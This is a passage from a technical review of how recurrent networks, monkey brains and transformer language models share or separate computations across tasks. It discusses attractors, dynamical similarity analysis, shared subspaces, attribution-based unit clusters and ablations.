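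Turner and Barak explain the sharing by the order in which attractors form. Early in training, activity always returns to zero. As the weights change, an attractor forms away from zero, and inputs from both tasks drive the state towards it. If both outputs can be read from that attractor, the error falls for both tasks, which leaves little pressure to form another. They confirmed this by tracking small networks through training and found that each drop in error coincided with an eigenvalue of the recurrent weights passing 1. In networks trained on two to six tasks that each required fixed points, the number of eigenvalues above 1 grew with the number of tasks if inactive outputs had to stay at zero, but only a single eigenvalue exceeded 1 if the error ignored them.

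This is only a tendency. Turner and Barak took networks that had already formed separate attractors and continued training them without the zero requirement. The attractors stayed separate, even with added noise.

Sharing an attractor doesn't mean that two tasks have similar answers, either. In further experiments, the networks had to output different functions of the last input $v$, including $v$, $1-v$ and $v^2$. All the tasks used one line attractor, and how far two tasks overlapped on it depended mostly on the steepness of their functions:

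$$d = \int \big(\,|\phi_1'(v)| - |\phi_2'(v)|\,\big)^2\, dv$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance is 0 between $v$ and $1-v$, and 1/3 between $v$ and $v^2$. The ordinary squared difference between the functions ranks the pairs the other way, with 1/3 for the first pair and 1/30 for the second, and it predicted the overlap much less well. The network can use the same states for $v$ and $1-v$ because one readout can reverse the sign of the other.

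A shared ring therefore does not prove that a network has learned a common subtask. In the 15-task network, though, all tasks use the same outputs, which count in every trial, so the pressure to separate states is stronger. The break between Anti and RT Go also suggests such a network does not share everything by default.

### A similarity measure with a partly known answer

Fixed-point analysis is impractical for comparing hundreds of networks. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested whether an automatic measure could detect shared dynamics instead. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) combines each population state with earlier states from the same trial. It then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the next combined state from the current one, and compares the matrices of two networks:

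$$d = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

The distance is the minimum over rotations and reflections $C$, so it does not depend on the order of the units. Suppose one network's state moves around a circle by 10 degrees per step and another's by 20. The circles have the same shape, but the distance is 0.25 rather than 0 because no choice of $C$ makes the two matrices equal.

Guilhot and colleagues trained networks on a compound task made up of known subtasks. Some networks learned it directly and served as the reference. Others first learned all or only some of the subtasks, and a further group had no training. Based on the findings of Driscoll's group, they predicted that dynamics would be most similar to the reference after full pre-training, less similar after partial pre-training, and least similar without training. Each group had 72 networks, and the researchers compared only networks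 with the same design choices.

DSA gave the predicted order, but centered kernel alignment and Procrustes analysis, two established measures that compare the shape of activity patterns, did not. Of the three, only DSA showed that larger differences in dynamics went with larger differences in accuracy, although it explained only 12 per cent of the variation.

This is a better test than most because the researchers controlled what each network had learned. But they knew only the expected order of the distances, not their correct values, and that order depends on Driscoll's account of how networks combine motifs. DSA also distinguished only between no, some and complete overlap in training, and did not detect gradual increases in partial overlap. Its advantage on simulated dynamics with added noise was small, so it is unclear why it did so much better on trained networks.

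The results differed for Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent model. Mamba networks learned the compound task faster and more reliably, but by the same measure, most trained groups had much the same recurrent dynamics as untrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for such a simple task, and that it learns mainly by changing how later layers use them, but they say this needs more detailed analysis. If they are right, looking for newly learned motifs in the recurrent part would miss most of what such a model learns.

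### Shared subspaces in animals

Researchers can't hold an animal's neural inputs constant or record every neuron, so they can't search for fixed points in the same way, but they can test whether the same directions of activity carry the same information in several tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three tasks that shared components, such as judging the category of a colour. They found that the same subspaces represented relevant information in more than one task. During a task, activity in the relevant sensory subspace led to activity in the relevant motor subspace. The monkeys had to work out which task was current, and Tafazoli and colleagues report that the animals engaged the shared subspaces according to their changing belief about the task. The review *Cognitive Control*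 reports that the subspaces generalised best in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

This goes beyond parallel task vectors because the subspaces carry information about particular stimuli and responses. But different connections could produce activity along the same directions, so the result does not establish that dynamics are reused in the way the ring attractor is. The monkeys had also practised all three tasks, so the result does not show how they would handle an unfamiliar combination.

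Other recordings also suggest that memory is partly independent of the task. *Compositional architecture* reports perpendicular prefrontal codes for the task and the remembered location in monkeys that had to move towards the location in one task and away from it in another. The same readout could therefore recover the location in both tasks. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found a shared memory subspace in the medial prefrontal cortex. Greater overlap was associated with better performance in this area, but not in the parietal cortex. A classifier trained in the active task failed when the animals received the stimuli passively, so the subspace is not just an automatic response to sounds.

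Some processing is specific to a task. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* reports that sensory activity in the frontal eye field changed with the task. The study's two monkeys did three tasks in separate blocks of trials, so slow drift in the recordings might account for some of the change.

Networks show a similar mixture of overlap and separation. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), 20 networks learned five choice tasks. While the rule cue was on, activity in four of the tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces, and activity in the fifth, which presented options in sequence, occupied a nearly perpendicular subspace. This overlap is weak evidence of shared computation because the cue was largely redundant for those four tasks. The activity may have been similar just because there was little need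 to distinguish the tasks before the options appeared.

### New tasks without further training

Free recombination requires performing a task correctly before any training on it. People can do this. In the experiment by Ito and colleagues, participants practised only 4 of the 64 rule combinations, which together covered all 12 rules. They were right 84 per cent of the time on the other 60, compared with 88 per cent on the practised ones and 25 per cent by guessing.

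In the same study, Ito and colleagues tried to give artificial networks this ability. The networks were feedforward with two hidden layers, so the results concern representations, not recurrent dynamics. They scored 23 per cent on the full task without pre-training, and only 32 per cent after pre-training on each rule separately. Other pre-training schemes included pairs of rules, and the researchers report excellent generalisation from their approach overall. During the combined pre-training, performance on untrained combinations rose together with the parallelism score. Learning every rule was evidently not enough, and practice in combining some rules may teach a network to combine others.

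An alternative is for the researcher to do the combining. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracted parts of a trained network that perform addition, multiplication and squaring, and connected them to compute

$$a(a+b) = a^2 + ab$$

One arrangement adds and then multiplies, while the other squares, multiplies and then adds. The extracted parts needed no retraining, which is evidence that they can work outside the network configuration where the researchers found them. But the researchers specified the order of operations and converted each part's output into a clean input for the next. Training a separate network for each of five tasks required 4.78 times the resources of joint training and extraction, so the approach may be practical even if the original network could not assemble the parts by itself.

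Other models have a separate mechanism for choosing which components to use. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, use one system to infer which computation a situation requires and another to carry it out with reusable recurrent components. They report fast generalisation to unseen tasks. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model that learns a set of modules and infers from a few examples how to combine them. These models show that reusable components can make new tasks easy to learn. But their designers built in the division between choosing a computation and performing it, so the results are not evidence that an ordinary recurrent network would develop the same ability.

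Evidence of recombination in animal recordings is still rare. The Transmitter's *Cortical area remixes macaques knowledge blocks to solve new problems* describes an experiment in which two macaques learned to draw simple symbols, such as circles and zigzags, each in a single stroke, and then had to use them in new problems. The researchers looked for neural activity that stays the same for a symbol across different drawings, changes sharply between symbols, and recombines when the monkey draws something new. Recombination is easier to detect in drawing, where the strokes follow one another, than in a task that combines an anti rule with a memory, where the two parts overlap in time and the rule changes what the network stores.

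## Whether the methods carry over to language models

Large language models also combine familiar tasks in new ways, for example when a user asks for a translation and a change of tense in one sentence. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all are transformers, which have only some of the features that make small recurrent networks convenient for population analysis.

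A transformer represents each token by a vector of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{x},\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \mathbf{x}'' = \mathbf{x}' + W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\,\mathbf{x}')$$

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately, and the entries of $f(W_{in}\mathbf{x}')$ are the activities of its units. Both blocks first rescale the vector, which the formula leaves out. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

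### Which axes to examine

Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. If a researcher rotated every residual-stream vector and undid the rotation in those matrices, the model's predictions would stay the same. The rescaling step and the training algorithm can still make some coordinates special in practice, but there is little reason to expect the coordinates to form functional clusters. Finding no clusters in the residual stream is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is modular.

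The feed-forward units are a better place to look, because $f$ acts on each of them separately, as it does in the recurrent networks. What to expect there depends on $f$. GPT-2, an early language model, uses a function that has no upper limit and never falls below about −0.17, so its units resemble the softplus and ReLU units that usually formed clusters. Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, multiply two numbers instead:

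$$a_i = s(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

where $s$ is a smooth version of ReLU. These activities can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and they have no upper limit. That is the one combination missing from the sweep of 256 recurrent networks. The argument from non-negative activity doesn't apply to such units, although the argument from interference might, so theory gives no firm prediction for the newer models.

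### More features than dimensions

The twenty-task network has 256 units and a handful of task variables. A language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, which it can do if the features share dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose three features use three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The readout along the first direction is 1 when its own feature is active and −0.5 when one of the others is. If only one feature is active at a time, a threshold at zero identifies it without error. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average magnitude of about 0.01, so many features can coexist with little interference.

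PCA handles the three features badly because, if they are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane and the two components it returns are arbitrary. Demixed PCA can still find a readout for a feature the researcher has labelled. Tensor component analysis (TCA) might recover all three features. Any two of their directions are linearly independent, so if the features also have three independent time courses and three independent patterns across prompts, Kruskal's sum is $2+3+3=8$. This just meets the $2R+2$ required for uniqueness with $R=3$ components. But TCA assumes that each feature keeps the same time course across prompts, which is rarely guaranteed in text.

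*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives in a recent benchmark of detecting concepts and steering models. The review attributes this to features that are correlated or that matter only in some contexts. PCA does better in some tests of locating features but generally trails simple supervised methods. This evidence counts less against dPCA, which, unlike PCA, uses labels.

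Superposition also doesn't rule out modularity. Saha and colleagues point out that superposition is about how features share dimensions, while modularity is about whether one computation can fail while another survives. A model's grammatical features might all share the dimensions of one subspace, and its arithmetical features those of another.

### Token position and layer in place of time

Token position in a transformer only partly substitutes for the time axis of a recurrent network, because attention lets the model read from any earlier token directly. A transformer that received a Dly Go trial as a series of tokens would not have to keep the stimulus direction active through the delay, as a recurrent network does. It could leave the direction in the stimulus token's vector and retrieve it at the go signal. A researcher who recorded only during the delay might find no trace of the direction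 and wrongly conclude that the model no longer stored it.

A transformer's layers run in order, and *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats the residual stream as a path through them, with two measurements per layer. The researchers pooled activity across prompts and layers, reduced it to two principal components, moved the state to points on a grid in that plane, and then let the model continue. This resembles pushing a recurrent network away from an attractor to see whether it returns.

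Fixed points, however, require the same function at every step, and each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. Suppose one layer turns $x$ into $0.5x+0.5$ and the next turns $x$ into $0.5x-0.5$. The state $x=1$ is a fixed point of the first layer, but the second moves it to 0. A researcher can still measure whether differences between states shrink. These two layers reduce a difference of 0.4 to 0.1, so they dampen disturbances even though they share no fixed point.

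Comparing two tasks by interpolating between their inputs is also awkward, because no text lies halfway between "same direction" and "opposite direction". A researcher can mix the vectors of the two instructions, but the mixture may be unlike any input the model was trained on.

To apply dPCA to a language model, the researcher has to decide what to treat as time. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) notes a similar choice in a related method that finds directions by regression. The regression coefficients change during a trial, so the researcher has to choose a reference time. In a transformer, the researcher has to choose both a layer and a token position.

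Few studies seem to have applied dPCA to language-model activity. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applied it to vectors representing segments of two kinds of narrative, with progress through the narrative as the time axis. The study then tested whether the shared temporal component could distinguish the first half of unrelated short stories from the second, using a component that separated the two kinds of narrative as a control. Testing on new stories is good practice, but the study's aim was to understand human thought, so it offers little evidence about how the model performs a task.

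### What counts as a task

Each task in the twenty-task network has its own rule channel, but in a language model a task is whatever set of prompts the researcher puts together, and the model may not treat them as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by the parts of the model that seemed to process them, without using task labels. In all three models tested, every cluster contained prompts from a single task, which is encouraging. But many clusters contained only one variant of a task. In GPT-2, for instance, prompts for working out which person receives an object fell into separate clusters for sentences with two people and with three.

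A tightly controlled task can provide matched conditions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) had a model play a game with 16 rounds and four choices, at two levels of reasoning, and averaged its activity for each combination of round, choice and reasoning level in each of 24 layers. This gives 3,072 averages of 2,880 numbers each, in nearly the form that dPCA needs. The researchers used ordinary PCA on one layer and one reasoning level at a time, which leaves 64 averages. With 64 states in 2,880 dimensions, a linear decoder could probably reproduce any labels, so a dPCA of these data would need to be tested on held-out games or compared with results from shuffled labels.

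Most text tasks are harder to control. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the task variance of feed-forward units in an agreement task and an addition task. In the agreement task, the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". The addition task has prompts such as "86 + 16 =". The agreement prompts have 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens equally often, while the addition prompts are all the same length. Both tasks use two instructions of equal length, each on half of the prompts. Three units respond as follows at the last token.

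| Unit | What changes its activity | Variance in agreement | Variance in addition | FTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subject: 0.7 if plural, 0.3 if singular | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Length: 0.1 for each token | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Instruction: 1 for one wording, 0 for the other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Only unit 1 carries the information that agreement depends on. Unit 2 looks just as specialised and has twice the variance, but it only tracks length. Unit 3 has the largest variance and seems to show that agreement and addition share a computation.

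A researcher can fix this by combining every length and wording equally often with singular and plural subjects, averaging over lengths and wordings, and only then computing the variance between singular and plural. In the agreement task, the variance of units 2 and 3 then drops to zero, while that of unit 1 stays at 0.04. This fails if length or wording differs systematically between singular and plural sentences. For example, if plural sentences were one token longer on average, unit 2 would still have a small variance no matter how many prompts the researcher used.

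*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined the differences between the vectors of paired words in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. In the first layer, the main component of these differences mostly reflected how much the words' last tokens differed in length.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing prompts that differed in one of six properties. The average differences in activity looked almost one-dimensional because they mostly reflected a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Training a classifier on each property is a better way to get past this signal, and it produced nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of 0.05 in a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. But this is weak evidence of six separate mechanisms, because random directions in a space that large are also nearly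 perpendicular.

### Separating syntax from meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to language models as to recurrent networks, aiming to find one subspace for a sentence's grammatical structure and another for its meaning. For training, they took 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning from a corpus of paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a new sentence to match the anchor sentence in each pair, keeping its structure but changing its content. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" is matched with "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting".

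The map had to bring each sentence close to its paraphrase in the meaning subspace and close to its structural partner in the syntax subspace. The researchers represented each sentence by the output of the model's penultimate layer, averaged over all tokens. They tested the map on 627 sentences from a brain-imaging study. Gemini wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 structural partners for each sentence.

The test is a search for nearest neighbours. For syntax, the candidates are one structural partner and 70 paraphrases, so a random choice is right about 1.4 per cent of the time. For meaning, the proportions are reversed. The selectivity for syntax is

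$$S_1 = \frac{\text{Syn}_{\text{Syn}} - \text{Sem}_{\text{Syn}}}{\text{Syn}_{\text{Syn}}}$$

where the first term is the success rate of the syntax subspace at finding the structural partner, and the second is that of the meaning subspace. The selectivity for meaning, $S_2$, works the same way. The values below count only the single nearest neighbour. (The main text attributes its table of results to GPT-2 XL, but the numbers match those for Pythia 410M in the appendix.)

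| Model | Kind of map | Syntax, $S_1$ | Meaning, $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | General linear | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | General linear | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | General linear | 0.95 | 0.79 |

In GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace finds the structural partner only about 5 per cent as often as the syntax subspace does. The index is a ratio, so it does not show how often either subspace succeeds. Success rates of 90 per cent for syntax and 5 per cent for meaning would give nearly the same value as 18 and 1 per cent.

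Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks, so their experiments do not support the abstract's claim that syntax and semantics dissociate under subspace ablation. In their discussion, they name a behavioural test of the language and vision subspaces as a next step. The retrieval results support the narrower claim that a linear map can separate information about structure from information about meaning in an averaged sentence vector. They do not show whether the model uses the two separately, since the motion direction in the group's own recurrent networks was easy to decode but hardly needed.

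An ablation would also take more than removing the learned subspace, because the map was fitted to averages over tokens. An intervention has to change the vectors of individual tokens, and the same directions may not separate syntax from meaning in those vectors.

The failure of permutations leaves open whether feed-forward units specialise. A layer's output is a residual-stream vector, so a map that can only reorder its coordinates is likely to do poorly.

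Shared words may contribute to the results for both subspaces. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this for paraphrases, which often have many words in common. They consider the syntax result more striking because structural partners rarely have the same token at the same position. But the two example sentences share "through", "their" and "when". If an earlier word is split into more tokens in one sentence than in the other, later shared words no longer line up and aren't counted, though they still contribute to an average over tokens. Counting shared words at any position would be a fairer check.

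The controls for flexible maps have been run only on recurrent networks and image models. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the map separated an image's content from its artistic style with selectivity ratios of 5.3 and 16.1, and shuffling the labels reduced both to about 1, the chance value. The same shuffling control would be just as easy to try on sentences. Across a range of subspace sizes, some maps for image models had condition numbers around 10,000. Maps that stretch this much can pull apart directions that differ by a hundredth of a degree, although the separation also held for maps that stretched much less.

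### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often find the brain areas for an ability with a localizer, which compares activity in a condition that needs the ability with activity in one that does not. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives the example of comparing stories about a person with a false belief with control stories about a picture with false information. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) explains that subtracting one condition's activity from the other's removes what is common to both. The effects of any other differences between the conditions, such as length and vocabulary, remain.

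*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) ran three localizers on a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of tissue. The measure of selectivity, $d'$, is the difference between responses to a localizer's two conditions, in standard deviations.

| Localizer | Contrast | $d'$ | Correct guesses from one such signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and lists of non-words | 1.39 | 76% |
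| Demanding thought | Arithmetic problems and questions about stories | 0.54 | 61% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and false photographs | 0.15 | 53% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal width. All three contrasts are highly significant, with $t$-values above 25, but for theory of mind this only means that a small difference is consistent across hundreds of units. The theory-of-mind contrast also has the best-matched conditions, so part of the decline down the table may come from removing differences in form.

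A unit's selectivity for a task does not establish that the model needs that unit to perform it. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ablated language-selective units and confirmed that language tasks depended on them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that extending the approach to reasoning gave mixed results.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

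Han and colleagues carried out the closest equivalent of the cluster experiments. They used 46 tasks from four domains, which they call language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two prompts with a small difference that changes the correct answer. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so length is not a source of difference within a pair.

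For every feed-forward unit they computed an attribution score at the last token:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{original} - z_i^{alternative}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The bracket is the change in the unit's activity between the two prompts, and the gradient estimates how strongly that activity affects the choice between the two answers. If a unit has an activity of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.1, its score is 0.15. Task variance would use only the change in activity, so a unit that detects plurals without affecting the verb would look important, whereas attribution gives that unit a score near zero.

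They then took the top 0.1 per cent of units for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

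Two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23 per cent of their top units, so even related tasks rely mostly on different units. Tasks from different domains share only about 6 per cent, but this is still some sixty times more than random sets of units would share.

For the causal test, the researchers took the top units of one task and replaced their activity during another task with what it would have been on the alternative prompt. This avoids unnatural activity values. Setting the activity to zero or to its average gave similar results.

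| Source of the units | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons, so it dominates the within-domain average. Weighting the four domains equally would lower that average to about 19 points. The within-domain drop is still clearly larger than the cross-domain drop in every domain and every model. Because each domain's units mainly affect accuracy in that domain, the difference can't be explained by some tasks being easier to disrupt than others.

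All six models multiply two numbers in each feed-forward unit, so activity can take either sign. If the models' domains do line up with units, specialisation does not require non-negative activity. Han and colleagues also note that the training objective has no energy penalty for active units, and suggest that interference between computations is enough to separate them.

The ablations are better evidence than the overlap figures that the domains line up with units. Two tasks that depend on the same directions would have the same top units even after a random rotation, just as they would have identical rows in a variance matrix, so overlap alone does not prove alignment. If a rotation had spread a task's effect evenly over the units, under simple assumptions the top 0.1 per cent of units would account for only about 1.3 per cent of it, or about 8 per cent if the task used a tenth of the layers.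 That seems too little to lower accuracy on related tasks by 26 points. A comparison with randomly rotated directions, like the one Yang's group made, would settle the question.

The physical tasks may have a confound. Seven of the nine use the same template, in which two solved examples come before the question and the answer is a label such as "floats" or "sinks". The minimal pairs cancel whatever the template contributes equally to both prompts, but not the process of matching a new case to the examples, so units for that process would look like units for physics. Putting some social tasks into the same template would show how much of the overlap comes from the template.

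Han and colleagues address the related worry that tasks in the same domain may group together only because they share vocabulary. They report direct controls for semantic similarity and also tested GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and everything else, but no finer divisions. I put more weight on the direct controls, because attribution has little to measure in a model that cannot do the task.

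*Beyond Patching* (2026) did find specialised parts in GPT-2 small. It sorted the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks into universal parts, parts shared by a family of tasks, and parts specific to one of 12 tasks. The universal parts had a causal effect on all 12 tasks, and the specialised parts were mostly attention heads in the last five of the model's 12 layers. This is compatible with Han's null result because the two studies used different tasks and looked at parts of very different sizes.

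*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for formal tasks (grammar and word knowledge) with circuits for functional tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. The two kinds overlapped little, and the functional circuits did not fully contain the formal ones, even though the questions were posed as text. This fits Han's separation between language and reasoning, and suggests that reasoning does not simply build on one complete language module.

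### Task vectors in context

The nearest counterpart to the rule input, which the experimenter supplies, is the function vector, which the model computes from examples. If a prompt lists "hot, cold; big, small; tall", the correct continuation is the opposite, "short", and certain attention heads produce a vector that represents this task. Researchers can extract the vector and add it to the residual stream of a different prompt.

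A model can also represent a task in more than one way. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified a second kind of task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the heads that produce it had little overlap with the top 20 heads for function vectors. In the twenty-task network, all information about the rule enters through one channel, so adding and subtracting channels covers all the task information the network receives. In a language model, arithmetic on function vectors may leave the other representation unchanged, which would make a failed sum hard to interpret.

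### Transformers trained on memory tasks

Training a transformer and a recurrent network on the same tasks would show which differences come from the architecture and which from language. Sikarwar and Zhang did the training part of this comparison, using small two-layer transformers and recurrent networks on the same ten working-memory tasks. The LSTM had the best average accuracy, followed by another gated network, the transformer and the plain recurrent network, whether the researchers matched the models by width or roughly by number of parameters.

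Recurrent networks remembered the first and last items of a list best, as people do, but the transformers did not. A small transformer's accuracy at first rose as the number of items to remember increased.

In one comparison of recurrent networks and transformers, every model learned a short vector for each task, much like the weights from a rule channel. The recurrent networks learned similar vectors for the five versions of a change-detection task, while the transformers' vectors for these versions were less similar. Relations between tasks that appear in a recurrent network's task inputs may therefore be absent from a transformer's, or appear only in later layers.

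Sikarwar and Zhang present task variances, FTV histograms and cluster lesions only for an LSTM, so their results don't show whether these analyses carry over to transformers. Repeating the analysis on the feed-forward units of their transformers would show whether units form the same clusters for the same tasks. The lesions would also need to change, because in the LSTM they cut only the connections from a cluster to the output classifiers and leave its influence on the other units intact.

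### Arguments for and against transfer

One reason to expect the methods to transfer is that recurrent networks and language models both seem to represent many variables as directions. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) relies on this idea when it recommends starting with PCA to generate hypotheses about language models. For example, *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, the first principal component captured most of the average difference between prompts that call for recall and those that call for reasoning.

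A difference in prompt format can also produce a dominant component, as the study of modified prompts found. Intervening on the direction, as the reasoning study later did, is more convincing evidence than finding the component alone, provided that the two sets of prompts match in length and style.

Researchers can run causal tests on both kinds of network, and Han and colleagues have shown that these tests work at scale. It is harder to show in a language model that a lesion leaves all other abilities intact. A researcher can test the twenty-task network on every task it has learned, but forty-six tasks are a tiny sample of what a language model can do. Units that look specific to formal reasoning may also serve abilities that nobody tested. Testing more tasks reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

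Scale is the most obvious objection. Han's models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward units, roughly 5,000 to 10,000 times as many as the reference network. Measures of single units, such as task variance and attribution, are still easy to apply at this scale. Methods that depend on how units vary together are harder to apply, since a covariance matrix for 2.5 million units has about three trillion distinct entries. Researchers can analyze one layer at a time, but they then miss computations that span several layers.

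A network's size might also affect whether clusters form, since Sikarwar and Zhang found them mostly in their smaller networks. But a language model has far more to learn, so it may be as short of capacity as a small network trained on ten tasks. Han's larger models also separated their domains more finely than GPT-2 did.

Control over training history is the hardest to reproduce in language models. Driscoll and colleagues chose which tasks each network learned first, so they could show that networks reuse old dynamics. With most language models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a supposedly new task appeared in the training text. Pythia is a partial exception, because its training text, the Pile, is a known dataset. Researchers could search the Pile for examples of a task, or train small models on versions without those examples and test whether the models can still perform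 the task by combining its parts.
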